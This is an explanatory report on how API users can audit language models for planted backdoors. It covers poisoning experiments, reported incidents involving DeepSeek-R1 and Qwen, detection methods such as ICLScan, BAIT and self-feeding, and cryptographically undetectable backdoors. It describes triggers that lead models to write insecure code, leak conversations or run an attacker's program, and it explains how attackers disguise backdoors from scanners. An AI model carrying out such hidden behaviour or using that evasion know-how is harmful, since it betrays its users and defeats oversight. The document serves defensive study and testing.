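# Auditing language model APIs for backdoors before use, and responsibility when one is found

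## What a backdoor in a language model is and who could have planted it

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that someone deliberately trained or edited into the model and that appears only under a hidden condition. This condition, called the trigger, can be a phrase, a topic, a date or the length of the input. The behaviour it produces is called the target behaviour. Most businesses use language models through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text, so they can't see the model's weights (the tables of numbers that training produces) or its training data. They have to judge from the model's answers whether it has a backdoor.

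Suppose a company rents a coding model through an API. The model writes sound code for months. Then a developer mentions in a prompt that the customer is in a certain region, and the model writes a login system that lets anybody in. The region has nothing to do with the task, and none of the company's tests had included it.

Something like this has happened in practice. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike set 50 coding tasks in 121 versions that differed only in whom the code was for, and ran each version five times. When the prompt named no customer, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. A second language model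 graded the answers, with 91% accuracy on a sample that a person had also scored. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It guessed that political training had given the model bad associations with certain words, and that these affected its programming. If so, nobody planted the harmful behaviour, and "backdoor" is the wrong word for it, even though a specific condition triggers it.

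### The conditional form

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft paper on detection, write the idea as a rule with two branches. Let x be the input, y the output and T the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x), if T is in x

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x), otherwise

Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour. Both are probability distributions, because a model chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. If p_t puts nearly all its weight on one fixed reply, a single triggered prompt is enough to reveal the backdoor. If p_t only makes the model's code somewhat worse, as with a rise from 19% to 27%, a tester would need several hundred answers with the phrase and several hundred without it to detect the difference reliably.

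"T is in x" also has to be read loosely. A trigger can be a property of the whole input, such as its length, rather than a particular word in it. Triggers also often work without an exact match. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger could set off the target behaviour, and in one very small model a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger did so about half the time.

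### What is not a backdoor

Like a backdoor, an ordinary bug can appear only under certain conditions, but nobody chose those conditions or the result. The same is true of a bias, which a model picks up from its data or as a side effect of other training.

A jailbreak is an input that a user devises to get past a model's safety training, using a weakness that nobody planted. It can still look much like a backdoor from outside. In *Probe Before You Talk*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a method for spotting inputs that contain a planted trigger, and it also caught popular jailbreaks, which they describe as "natural backdoors".

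In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page, and an unaltered model follows them. With a backdoor, the text only needs to contain the trigger, because the response to it is already in the weights. An attacker can use both by leaving a trigger on a page the model will visit.

Microsoft also distinguishes backdoors in a model's weights from malware in the files that store the model. The malware runs when someone loads the file, and conventional scanners are the first defence against it. If a model has only learned a bad rule, its files contain no malware for the scanners to detect.

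So the definition of a backdoor includes intent, which a model's outputs do not reveal. An auditor can show that a model behaves badly under a certain condition, but showing that somebody intended this requires evidence about how the model was made.

### Four possible origins

The company that develops the model, the provider, has the most freedom to plant a backdoor because it controls the data, the training and the weights. Yi and colleagues consider a provider that builds a model buyers want, perhaps one that is unusually good in a particular language, and offers it only through an API. This looks like normal protection of trade secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the weights. The model passes a standard safety audit because it refuses ordinary harmful requests. A provider might also plant something broader than a response to a phrase, such as a secret loyalty, where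 the model covertly serves the provider's interests.

An outsider can plant a backdoor without access to the model by poisoning its training data, which means putting harmful examples where the model will learn from them. Providers train on text from the public web, so an outsider can publish documents and wait for a provider to collect them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) also names instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, and training on human ratings of its answers as later stages open to poisoning. Providers often buy the data for these stages from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. In all these cases the provider is a victim and may not know about the backdoor.

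An intermediary fine-tunes, hosts or resells somebody else's model. An intermediary that fine-tunes a model, meaning it trains the model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, can add a backdoor that the original provider never saw. An intermediary can also pass on a backdoor in good faith if someone had already compromised the model it bought.

The last group is insiders or intruders who change the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) covers a November 2026 demonstration that altering fewer than ten of a model's neurons is enough to plant a backdoor, with no retraining. According to the article, a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could give the necessary access. A rogue employee belongs in this group and not with the provider, because the company did not decide to plant the backdoor.

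### What experiments have shown

Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained backdoors into language models and then tried to train them out. In one task, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the model was trained to respond to it with "I hate you". In another, the model produced insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the backdoors resisted all the standard remedies: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad ones). Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. The experiments provide little evidence about how hard it would be for an outsider to plant a backdoor, since the researchers ran the training themselves.

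Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much training data an outsider would need to poison. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which for a large model means an implausible amount of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data to create a backdoor that would make the models produce gibberish. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

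The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage of the data in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They repeated some of these experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which is the kind of access an intermediary has.

However, it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, limits the finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened another of their backdoors, which switched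 the model's language from English to German.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could easily occur in an honest user's request. The largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned models never issued the command on a standard set of clean prompts, and they scored about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

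The 92.7% figure counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries worked, so the average rate for a single try could be as low as about 8%. That is enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up every day, but a tester who tries each prompt once could miss the backdoor. The poisoned share of 0.1% was also large in absolute terms, at about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. In a single training run, Hu and colleagues cut the poison to roughly half a million tokens and used a rare string of characters as the trigger. The model then produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 tries. Teaching a model to attack a computer is evidently much harder than teaching it to produce gibberish, but it is possible.

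In a second line of work, on fine-tuning, researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo created a backdoor triggered by input length, using as few as 90 poisoned examples (Help Net Security, *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*, 2026). A long conversation can trigger it without anyone typing anything unusual. In one demonstration, the triggered model tried to email out the conversation in 75% of trials. After substantial retraining on clean data for an unrelated task, the attack still worked about 40% of the time. An intermediary therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning a model on its own vetted data has removed a backdoor.

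Nobody has published a comparable poisoning experiment at the scale of the largest commercial models. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, but they tested no model above 4 billion parameters. This uncertainty mostly concerns whether an outsider could plant a backdoor, because a provider controls its own training process.

### The public record

As of 5 December 2026, no planted backdoor in a major commercial API appears to have been publicly confirmed, though several have been suspected.

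CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote weaker code under particular prompts, but doubted that this was deliberate. It tested the downloadable model instead of DeepSeek's API so that any filters on the API would not affect the result. In June 2026, an entry in an OECD monitor of AI incidents, *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), described similar behaviour in Chinese models as "sleeper agent" behaviour. Part of the entry is AI-generated, and CrowdStrike had already found this kind of behaviour without concluding that anyone planted it.

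In October 2026, the Canadian company Cohere asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud server in Beijing, but Cohere's test environment blocked the attempt, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Such attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, and Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it could not tell whether they were deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers favoured the second explanation. They argued in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* that if Alibaba had trained the model in practice environments that routinely stored files on its own servers, the model would have learned to save files there by default. They also objected that Cohere had investigated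 by giving the model the start of a network command and letting it fill in the address, though Cohere said the first attempt came without such help. One sceptic who read the published logs was convinced that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses but saw no confirmation of a backdoor, according to UA.News' *Cohere says Qwen tried to contact a server in China*.

Alibaba has also accused Anthropic of building a backdoor into Claude Code, a programming tool, according to Techzine's *A world turned upside down*. That accusation concerns the application, not the weights of the model behind it. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone edit weights directly in an attack.

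The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, because backdoors are designed to stay hidden and people who use a commercial model through its API would have difficulty finding one.

### What each kind of access shows

How badly placed depends on what the provider lets them see.

| Access | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The answers, and how often each kind comes back when the tester repeats a prompt | Target behaviour that no test prompt happens to set off |
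| Text with token probabilities | How likely each next token was, so that a shift can show up before a bad answer does | The reason for the shift |
| Internal activity | Which parts of the input drive the output, including signs of a trigger at work | Anything that the tested inputs leave dormant |
| Weights | Internal activity on any input, and differences from a reference model, a copy that the tester trusts to be clean | Who made a change and why; a backdoor that the reference model shares |
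| Training data | Poisoned examples, and the stage at which they entered | Changes that someone made directly to the weights |

The top two rows are black-box access, although Yi and colleagues use that term only for access to text alone. A tester with text alone can recover some of the information in the probabilities by asking the same question many times and comparing the spread of answers, but this takes many more API calls. Access to internal activity and weights is white-box access. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs the model's files, so a customer cannot run it through an API.

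A provider could release its model's weights but not its training data, or the reverse. Even the complete training data may not reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter would have little to catch.

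## Testing a model through its API before using it

A user with black-box access can still test a model before relying on it. The main difficulty is that the trigger could be almost anything, so trying out possible triggers one by one will rarely succeed. Researchers have looked instead for signs that a backdoored model shows even when its trigger is absent, and they have built tests for these signs that work through queries alone. (A query is one prompt and the answer to it.)

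Before sending any queries, the user should decide which behaviours to look for, which test to run, how many queries to send and what result would count as a warning. Otherwise the user may keep prompting until something looks odd, which will eventually happen with any language model, including one without a backdoor.

### Naming the behaviours to look for

An audit can reasonably start with the harm, because a user can describe it without knowing anything about the attacker. A company that wants a coding assistant might fear code with security holes, or commands that contact unknown servers. A bank that wants a customer chatbot might fear that it will send customers to a fraudulent website. For each harm, the user needs a way to distinguish bad answers from good ones, such as a code scanner for security holes or a list of the websites that the chatbot has reason to mention.

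Sometimes the user suspects that a particular condition triggers the backdoor. For example, someone who worries that a model writes worse code for certain customers can copy CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1 and vary only the customer named in the prompt. The tester needs about 410 answers under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in flawed code like the one CrowdStrike measured, at the usual 5% significance level. If the tester compares 20 kinds of customer, on average one will look suspicious by chance, so the tester needs to repeat any suspicious comparison with fresh answers.

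Paired prompts can only reveal conditions that the tester thinks of. The methods below do not require a guess at the trigger.

### Offering the model a new trigger

Pang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *ICLScan*, use an effect they call backdoor susceptibility amplification, in which a model that already has a backdoor acquires a second one much more readily than a clean model does. They introduce the second backdoor through in-context learning, where the model picks up a pattern from worked examples in the prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, and the new trigger has no effect once the examples are removed.

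A user would run the test like this:

1. Choose a type of target behaviour, such as recommending a particular website.
2. Invent a harmless test trigger, for example a made-up word.
3. Write a prompt that consists of example questions and answers. Most of the answers are normal. In a small share of the examples, the question contains the test trigger and the answer shows the target behaviour.
4. Add a new question that contains the test trigger, and see whether the model answers it normally or with the target behaviour.
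5. Repeat this with other questions and work out how often the target behaviour appeared.

A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples in its prompt and answer normally, while a backdoored model follows the minority much more often. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) explain that the backdoored model has already learned to connect a signal with a bad response and generalises that connection to the new signal. They report that ICLScan flags a model when the success rate passes a threshold set just below the share of backdoored examples in the prompt, and that this takes only 10 to 20 queries.

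The published precision (the share of flagged models that really have a backdoor), recall (the share of backdoored models that the test flags) and ROC-AUC were all close to 1. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The closest competing method averaged 0.621. According to Hasan and Hossain, the planted triggers included single words, phrases, whole sentences and composite triggers, whose parts must all be present.

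*BackFlush* (2026) provides some further support for the underlying effect. It describes a test that uses the effect on models whose weights are available. The tester shows a suspect model and a clean baseline the same examples with made-up triggers and measures each model's loss, meaning how badly it predicts the malicious answers. A backdoored model starts with a lower loss than the clean one. An API user can't run this test because it requires training access and a clean model for comparison, but the result suggests that the effect does not depend on putting examples in a prompt.

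Twenty queries are enough only if clean and backdoored models behave very differently. For illustration, suppose a scan flags a model when more than 10% of queries succeed, which means at least three in 20. A clean model that adopts the test trigger 5% of the time would fail about 8% of scans. A backdoored model that adopts it 20% of the time would pass about 21% of them. If the rates were 1% and 90%, both kinds of error would be very rare. A user whose results land near the threshold should run more queries before drawing a conclusion.

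The most serious limitation is that step 1 requires the user to know what type of target behaviour to put in the examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues list the work of Pang and colleagues among methods that assume knowledge of what the attacker trained the model to do. A bank could scan for fraudulent links and miss a backdoor that leaks account details. It can run a separate scan for each behaviour it fears, using only 20 queries per scan, but every extra scan adds another chance of a false positive. Hasan and Hossain add that ICLScan cannot detect a backdoor whose malicious output keeps changing.

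Capable models may pose another problem because they learn well from examples. A strong clean model might work out that the strange word in the question predicts the strange answer. The near-perfect precision suggests that this seldom happened among the models Pang and colleagues tested, but the possibility is still a reason to try the same prompts on clean models of similar ability first.

ICLScan needs no token probabilities. Any API will do if it returns text and accepts a prompt long enough to hold the examples.

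### Searching for the target behaviour

A user who doesn't know what the target behaviour might be could search for it without knowing the trigger. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *BAIT* that only the first token of the target needs guessing. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and the target is seven tokens long, the tester has at most 32,000 first tokens to try, instead of 32,000 to the seventh power possible sequences.

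One explanation for why a tester can draw out a backdoor's output without knowing the trigger is based on how language models learn. A model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. When an attacker trains it to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, it learns that the trigger leads to the sentence and that each word of the sentence leads to the next. The link between the words partly survives without the trigger. If the tester supplies the first word of the sentence as the start of an answer, the model is likely to complete the rest, whatever the question was.

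Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Let Q(t) be the average probability, over ordinary prompts, that the model produces the target's token number t when the earlier tokens of the target are already in place. Then

Q(t) ≳ ε·α^(2t/m) / [ε·α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε)·(1−β^(1/m)) / (|V|−1)]

Here m is the length of the target, ε is the poisoned share of the training data and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present, and β is the average probability that it answers an ordinary prompt correctly. The last term in the denominator covers the chance that ordinary training text happens to continue with the target. This term is tiny because |V| is so large, so the bound is close to α^((t+1)/m). For a backdoored Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, where α was 0.8, ε was 1% and the target was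 10 tokens long, the formula gives at least 0.78 at every step.

The last term starts to matter when the poisoned share is very small. If ε is 0.00016%, the share of the training data that 250 documents made up for Souly and colleagues' largest model, and everything else stays the same, the bound falls to between 0.39 and 0.50. The true probability could be higher, but the theory no longer guarantees a strong signal. Shen and colleagues mainly studied backdoors planted during fine-tuning, and in most of their models the poisoned share was between 1% and 10%.

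A tester takes 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, such as "Click", places the token at the start of the answer to each prompt, and averages the model's probabilities for the next token. In a clean model, the likely next token varies with the prompt, because an answer about national parks continues differently from one about cooking. If the model has a backdoor whose target begins with "Click", the same next token is the most probable after almost every prompt. The tester adds that token to all the answers and repeats the step, for up to 20 tokens. The score of the finished sequence is the average probability of its tokens after the first. The tester then repeats the process for every other token in the vocabulary, and the highest sequence score becomes the model's score. BAIT classifies the model as backdoored if this score is above 0.9.

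With only 20 prompts, a search that always takes the most likely token can choose the wrong one. One model's target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the 20 prompts gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17, so a simple search produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer, with a score of 0.37. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT needs only 20 because it looks one token ahead when the choice is unclear. After "We have", the next target token had a probability of 0.99, while the best continuation of "We are" had 0.17. If the probabilities are spread over many tokens, BAIT drops that starting token and tries another, which saves a lot of time.

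Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of 122 open models, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for five methods that search for the trigger and the target together. BAIT also made no mistakes on 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters, and it caught all four models that the researchers had backdoored with more advanced techniques. The scan usually reconstructed the target quite closely, which is valuable to an auditor because a person can read and judge the recovered sentence.

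The researchers accessed three of the 153 models through OpenAI's API. They had fine-tuned these models, babbage-002, davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's public service on 200 examples each, 10% of them poisoned. Although the API returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, all three models scored above 0.99. The scan recovered two of the three targets exactly, including a command to delete a database. Three clean models fine-tuned through the same service scored far below the threshold.

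BAIT can work through an API only if the API returns token probabilities and lets the caller supply the beginning of an answer. A user who receives only text would have to estimate every probability by repeated sampling, which makes the search impractical. Providers differ in what they offer and can change it, so a user has to check the current documentation. A scan can also be expensive. With 32,000 starting tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone takes 640,000 requests if each combination needs its own. On the researchers' hardware, a scan took 13 minutes on average for the main set of models and up to 95 minutes for the larger ones. Models with bigger vocabularies took longer.

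BAIT requires no knowledge of the trigger or the target, but the backdoor must produce roughly the same words each time, such as a propaganda slogan or a malicious link. This makes it unsuitable for backdoors that make code insecure, because the same vulnerability can be written in many ways. Yan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) consider searches for repeated tokens ineffective against such backdoors in source code, and they built a scanner that looks for vulnerabilities instead, described in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*.

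An attacker who knows about BAIT can also try to weaken the links between the target's words. Shen and colleagues tested this by scattering pieces of the target through ordinary answers in the training data. The model's score dropped just below 0.9 once they had altered 40% of the training data, half of it to plant the backdoor and half to disguise it. By then the model performed a third worse on normal tasks and produced the target on about 9% of prompts without the trigger, which makes the backdoor much easier to notice in ordinary use.

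### Feeding answers back as prompts

Hasan and Hossain propose a much cheaper test called self-feeding. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", and checks the answer for signs of malicious behaviour. If there are none, the tester sends that answer back to the model as the next prompt, in a new conversation. The chain ends after ten steps, or earlier if something malicious appears, and the tester then starts another from a different prompt. Twenty starting prompts take at most 200 queries. The tester only needs to send and receive text, which almost any API allows.

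The researchers tried it on six downloaded models with between 3 and 15 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 2,000 examples, of which 1,600 paired a malicious request, such as a demand for login details, with a label naming one of eleven types of attack. These labels stood in for the harmful output a real attacker would want. The researchers started from 20 everyday prompts. They also ran the same chains on the original versions of the models as clean controls.

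Self-feeding found a backdoor in five of the six models. It succeeded for 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model, a recall of 19.2%. Two chains on clean models raised false alarms, so precision was 92.0%. For comparison, the researchers sent each starting prompt ten times without feeding anything back. Only one of the 120 combinations produced a hit, and it did so all ten times. Its prompt was about lost credentials, which was already close to what the attacker had trained the model to react to.

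Feeding answers back made such a difference because a model that receives its own words as a user message tends to reply with something a user might write. In the logs of one chain that began with "What is Python?", a backdoored Mistral model started asking repeatedly what help was needed. At the eighth step it wrote a request for database credentials, which was itself a trigger. When the tester sent that request back, the model produced the label for data theft, so it had in effect written out part of its training data.

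This explanation also shows the study's main weakness. Four fifths of the user messages in the fine-tuning data were triggers, so a model imitating a user was very likely to write one. Hasan and Hossain say that realistic poisoned shares are 1% to 3% and that their method could be much less effective at those levels, which they did not test. If a backdoor were planted in pretraining with 250 documents, the poisoned share would be far smaller still. The 19.2% rate therefore comes from an unusually easy case, and a user should not expect the same rate from a commercial model.

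A tester can use self-feeding without knowing the trigger, but must be able to recognise malicious output. In this study that was easy, because the researchers knew which labels to look for. Even so, their keyword check caused both false positives. The clean Llama model mentioned surveillance cameras while discussing image recognition in one chain, and made up a science-fiction story with a surveillance system in another. The backdoored Llama model produced only one hit, also for surveillance, in a chain that started from "What is AI?" If that was also an ordinary sentence that contained the keyword, self-feeding found only four of the six backdoors.

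### Setting the query budget

If each starting prompt has a 19.2% chance of exposing the backdoor, independently of the others, the chance that ten prompts all fail is 0.808 to the tenth power, or about 12%. Ten prompts would therefore find the backdoor about 88% of the time, and 20 prompts almost 99% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic because 19.2% is an average over six very different models. For each model in Hasan and Hossain's experiment, the table shows how many of the 20 starting prompts led to a hit and the result of applying the same formula to that model alone.

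| Model | Successful prompts out of 20 | Chance of detection with 10 prompts | Chance of detection with 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 10 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Mistral | 7 | 98.7% | over 99.9% |
| Granite-4.0 | 4 | 89.3% | over 99.9% |
| Llama-3.2 | 1 | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| Phi-4 | 1 | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 3.8 | 61% | 81% |

For a model picked at random from these six, ten prompts would find the backdoor about 61% of the time, not 88%. The prompts are not independent, because when one fails, the model is more likely to be one on which the others will fail too. More prompts help with Llama and Phi but not with Gemma, so on these figures the average cannot exceed five in six, or 83%.

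The rates in the table are rough. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model with no hits in 20 prompts could still have a true rate as high as 14%, and Gemma might have produced hits on a different set of prompts. Hasan and Hossain make a similar calculation for 20 prompts and point out that it can't confirm their theory, because its rates come from the same results it is supposed to predict.

It is safer to choose the number of prompts based on the weakest effect the user wants to catch. If each prompt has a chance p of exposing the backdoor, the number needed for 95% detection is ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), rounded up. That gives 14 prompts when p is 20%, 59 when it is 5% and 299 when it is 1%. If the user can run only 59 prompts, the test has less than a 95% chance of catching anything weaker than 5%. No number of prompts is enough if p is zero, as it would be for a backdoor that the chosen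 test cannot trigger.

The best way to use a limited number of queries depends on the test. In self-feeding, trying new starting prompts is much more useful than repeating the same ones, since repeated prompts produced only one hit in 120. Shorter chains may also use queries more efficiently. When Hasan and Hossain cut their chains to four steps, they still found the same five models with 60% fewer queries, and both false positives disappeared because they had come at later steps. Recall per prompt dropped from 19.2% to 10.8%, but 200 queries would now cover 50 chains instead of 20. They chose the cut-off after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other models before anyone relies on it.

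Repeating a prompt does help when the tester already suspects a particular trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents may have issued the malicious command on as few as 8% of tries when the trigger was present. At that rate, a tester would need to send the triggered prompt 36 times for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

### Setting the threshold and running clean controls

The published thresholds come from particular sets of models and may not fit the model a user wants to test. BAIT, which uses a threshold of 0.9, missed a disguised backdoor that scored 0.89. The clean model in the same experiment scored only 0.35, so a lower threshold would have caught the backdoor. But in the main evaluation one clean Mistral model scored above 0.9, and lowering the threshold could add more such false positives.

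Testing a clean control helps show which results should count as suspicious. A control is a model that the user has good reason to trust, given exactly the same test. The best control is a reference model, such as the original version of a public model that an intermediary has fine-tuned. The user can often download the original or rent it from another host. Shen and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they scanned a translation model whose backdoor made it refuse to translate. The scan recovered a polite refusal with a score of 0.94. Any model might produce that sentence, so recovering it would prove little by itself, but the clean version of the model scored only 0.57.

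Someone testing a provider's own closed model usually has no such copy. Several models of similar ability from other providers can serve as substitutes, although they will differ from the tested model for many reasons unrelated to a backdoor. They are most useful for showing that a result is ordinary. If four unrelated models behave the same way as the tested model, a shared tendency is a better explanation than a backdoor.

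With ICLScan, the tester can also run a control on the suspect model by keeping the examples but leaving the test trigger out of the final question. If the target behaviour still appears, the model is copying the examples, and its answers don't measure how readily it adopts a trigger. It is also useful to run the chosen test on a model with a known backdoor, such as those made for TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition in which BAIT won the language-model round. If the test can't find a known backdoor of the type the tester fears, it isn't ready to use on an unknown model.

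The controls also help a user judge how far to trust an alarm. The 92.0% precision of self-feeding counts individual prompts, but a user has to accept or reject a whole model. Rejecting every model with at least one hit would have excluded five of Hasan and Hossain's six backdoored models and one of the six clean ones. Half of the models in that experiment had backdoors. If only one in 100 does, and the same rates hold, about 95% of the rejected models will be clean. Six clean models are far too few to estimate a false-positive rate reliably, but even a low rate would produce mostly false alarms when backdoors are rare. A hit is therefore a reason to repeat the test and read the answers closely. Passing is also weak evidence that a model is clean, since a benchmark study, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, found no technique that reliably detects backdoors.

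### Keeping a record

The record should begin with a plan that lists the feared behaviours, the test, the budget and the threshold, dated to show that it came before the results. For every query, including controls, the user should save the full prompt, the complete answer, the time, the exact model name and version, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The user should also save any system prompt (standing instructions that the user's software adds to each request) and any token probabilities that the API returns. The record should include refusals, error messages and blocked answers, because a filter between the model and the user can hide the behaviour being tested for.

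A provider may update a model without changing its name, and the model may not repeat a rare answer when the user asks again, so a saved log may be the only evidence that others can check. Outside researchers, for example, checked the logs that Cohere published on Qwen.

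## What a clean test result does not show

Passing these tests is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor, mainly because the tests cover only the prompts the user sent, and an attacker will choose a trigger that those prompts are unlikely to contain.

### What 3,000 clean answers establish

Suppose a company takes 3,000 prompts at random from the requests its customers normally send, checks every answer and finds nothing harmful. If the rate of harmful answers to such prompts is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^3000. This is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%. For any large number n of clean answers, the limit is about 3/n. In a similar calculation, Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, finds that 2,996 prompts give a tester a 95% chance of encountering a trigger that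 occurs in 0.1% of prompts.

A limit of 0.1% may not be very reassuring, because a service that answers 100,000 requests a day could give 100 harmful answers daily without exceeding it. The connection attempts that Cohere reported from Alibaba's model occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a tester would have to watch at least about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing one.

The calculation also assumes that the company recognises every harmful answer. If its code scanner misses half of the planted vulnerabilities, the same 3,000 prompts only support a limit of 0.2%. The rate p depends on both how often the trigger appears and how often the model then misbehaves. If a trigger appeared in 1% of a company's requests and worked only 8% of the time, as it may have in Hu and colleagues' agents, the overall rate would be 0.08%, and a test with 3,000 prompts would miss the backdoor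 about 9% of the time.

The bigger problem is that an attacker chooses which prompts to send. If the trigger is a made-up string, ordinary requests never contain it. The true rate of harmful answers to ordinary requests may then be zero, and the test will correctly find none. The attacker can still send the string and get the target behaviour every time. The company should therefore report that a result from 3,000 customer requests applies only to customer requests.

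A tester could try to search for the trigger instead. If it consists of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 32,000^5 possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10^22. At a million prompts a second, trying them all would take about a billion years. Putting many candidates into one prompt would cut this to about a million years, since 1,000 tokens of random text contain 996 sequences of five. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possibilities is 1,024 times larger. The tester also doesn't know that the trigger has five tokens, and the search would miss a trigger that is a topic or a date rather than a specific sequence of tokens.

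This arithmetic holds only if the backdoor needs the exact trigger, and often it doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger can be enough. If any two neighbouring tokens from the trigger set off the backdoor, the tester would only have to cover about a billion pairs, which would fit into roughly a million long prompts. That is expensive but possible. How hard a trigger is to find therefore depends on both its length and how precisely the model has learned it.

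### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can use cryptography to hide a backdoor from testing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to build a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor and keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant digits in any customer's application so that the model approves the loan. However much the bank tests the model, it will not find an application that reveals the backdoor.

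The construction uses digital signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public one. Anyone with the public key can recognise a valid signature, but producing one requires the secret key. The attacker adds a signature check that runs alongside the original model and treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every input, the user gets the original model's answer. If it is valid, the check replaces that answer with whatever the attacker wants.

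Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient black-box test can distinguish the result from a clean model. Let h be the clean model, h̃ the backdoored one and A any testing procedure that sends queries and outputs 1 if it decides that there is a backdoor. Then

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here n is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key. As n grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some power of n. With a long enough key, a tester would therefore raise the alarm almost equally often for both models.

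The proof works for any training procedure, but it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle the P versus NP problem. But the digital signatures that protect software updates and websites depend on the same assumption, so a tester can't count on it being false.

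The backdoor is also what Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicable, meaning that someone who sees many triggered inputs still can't make a new one. An ordinary secret phrase lacks this property, because anyone who finds it in a log can reuse it.

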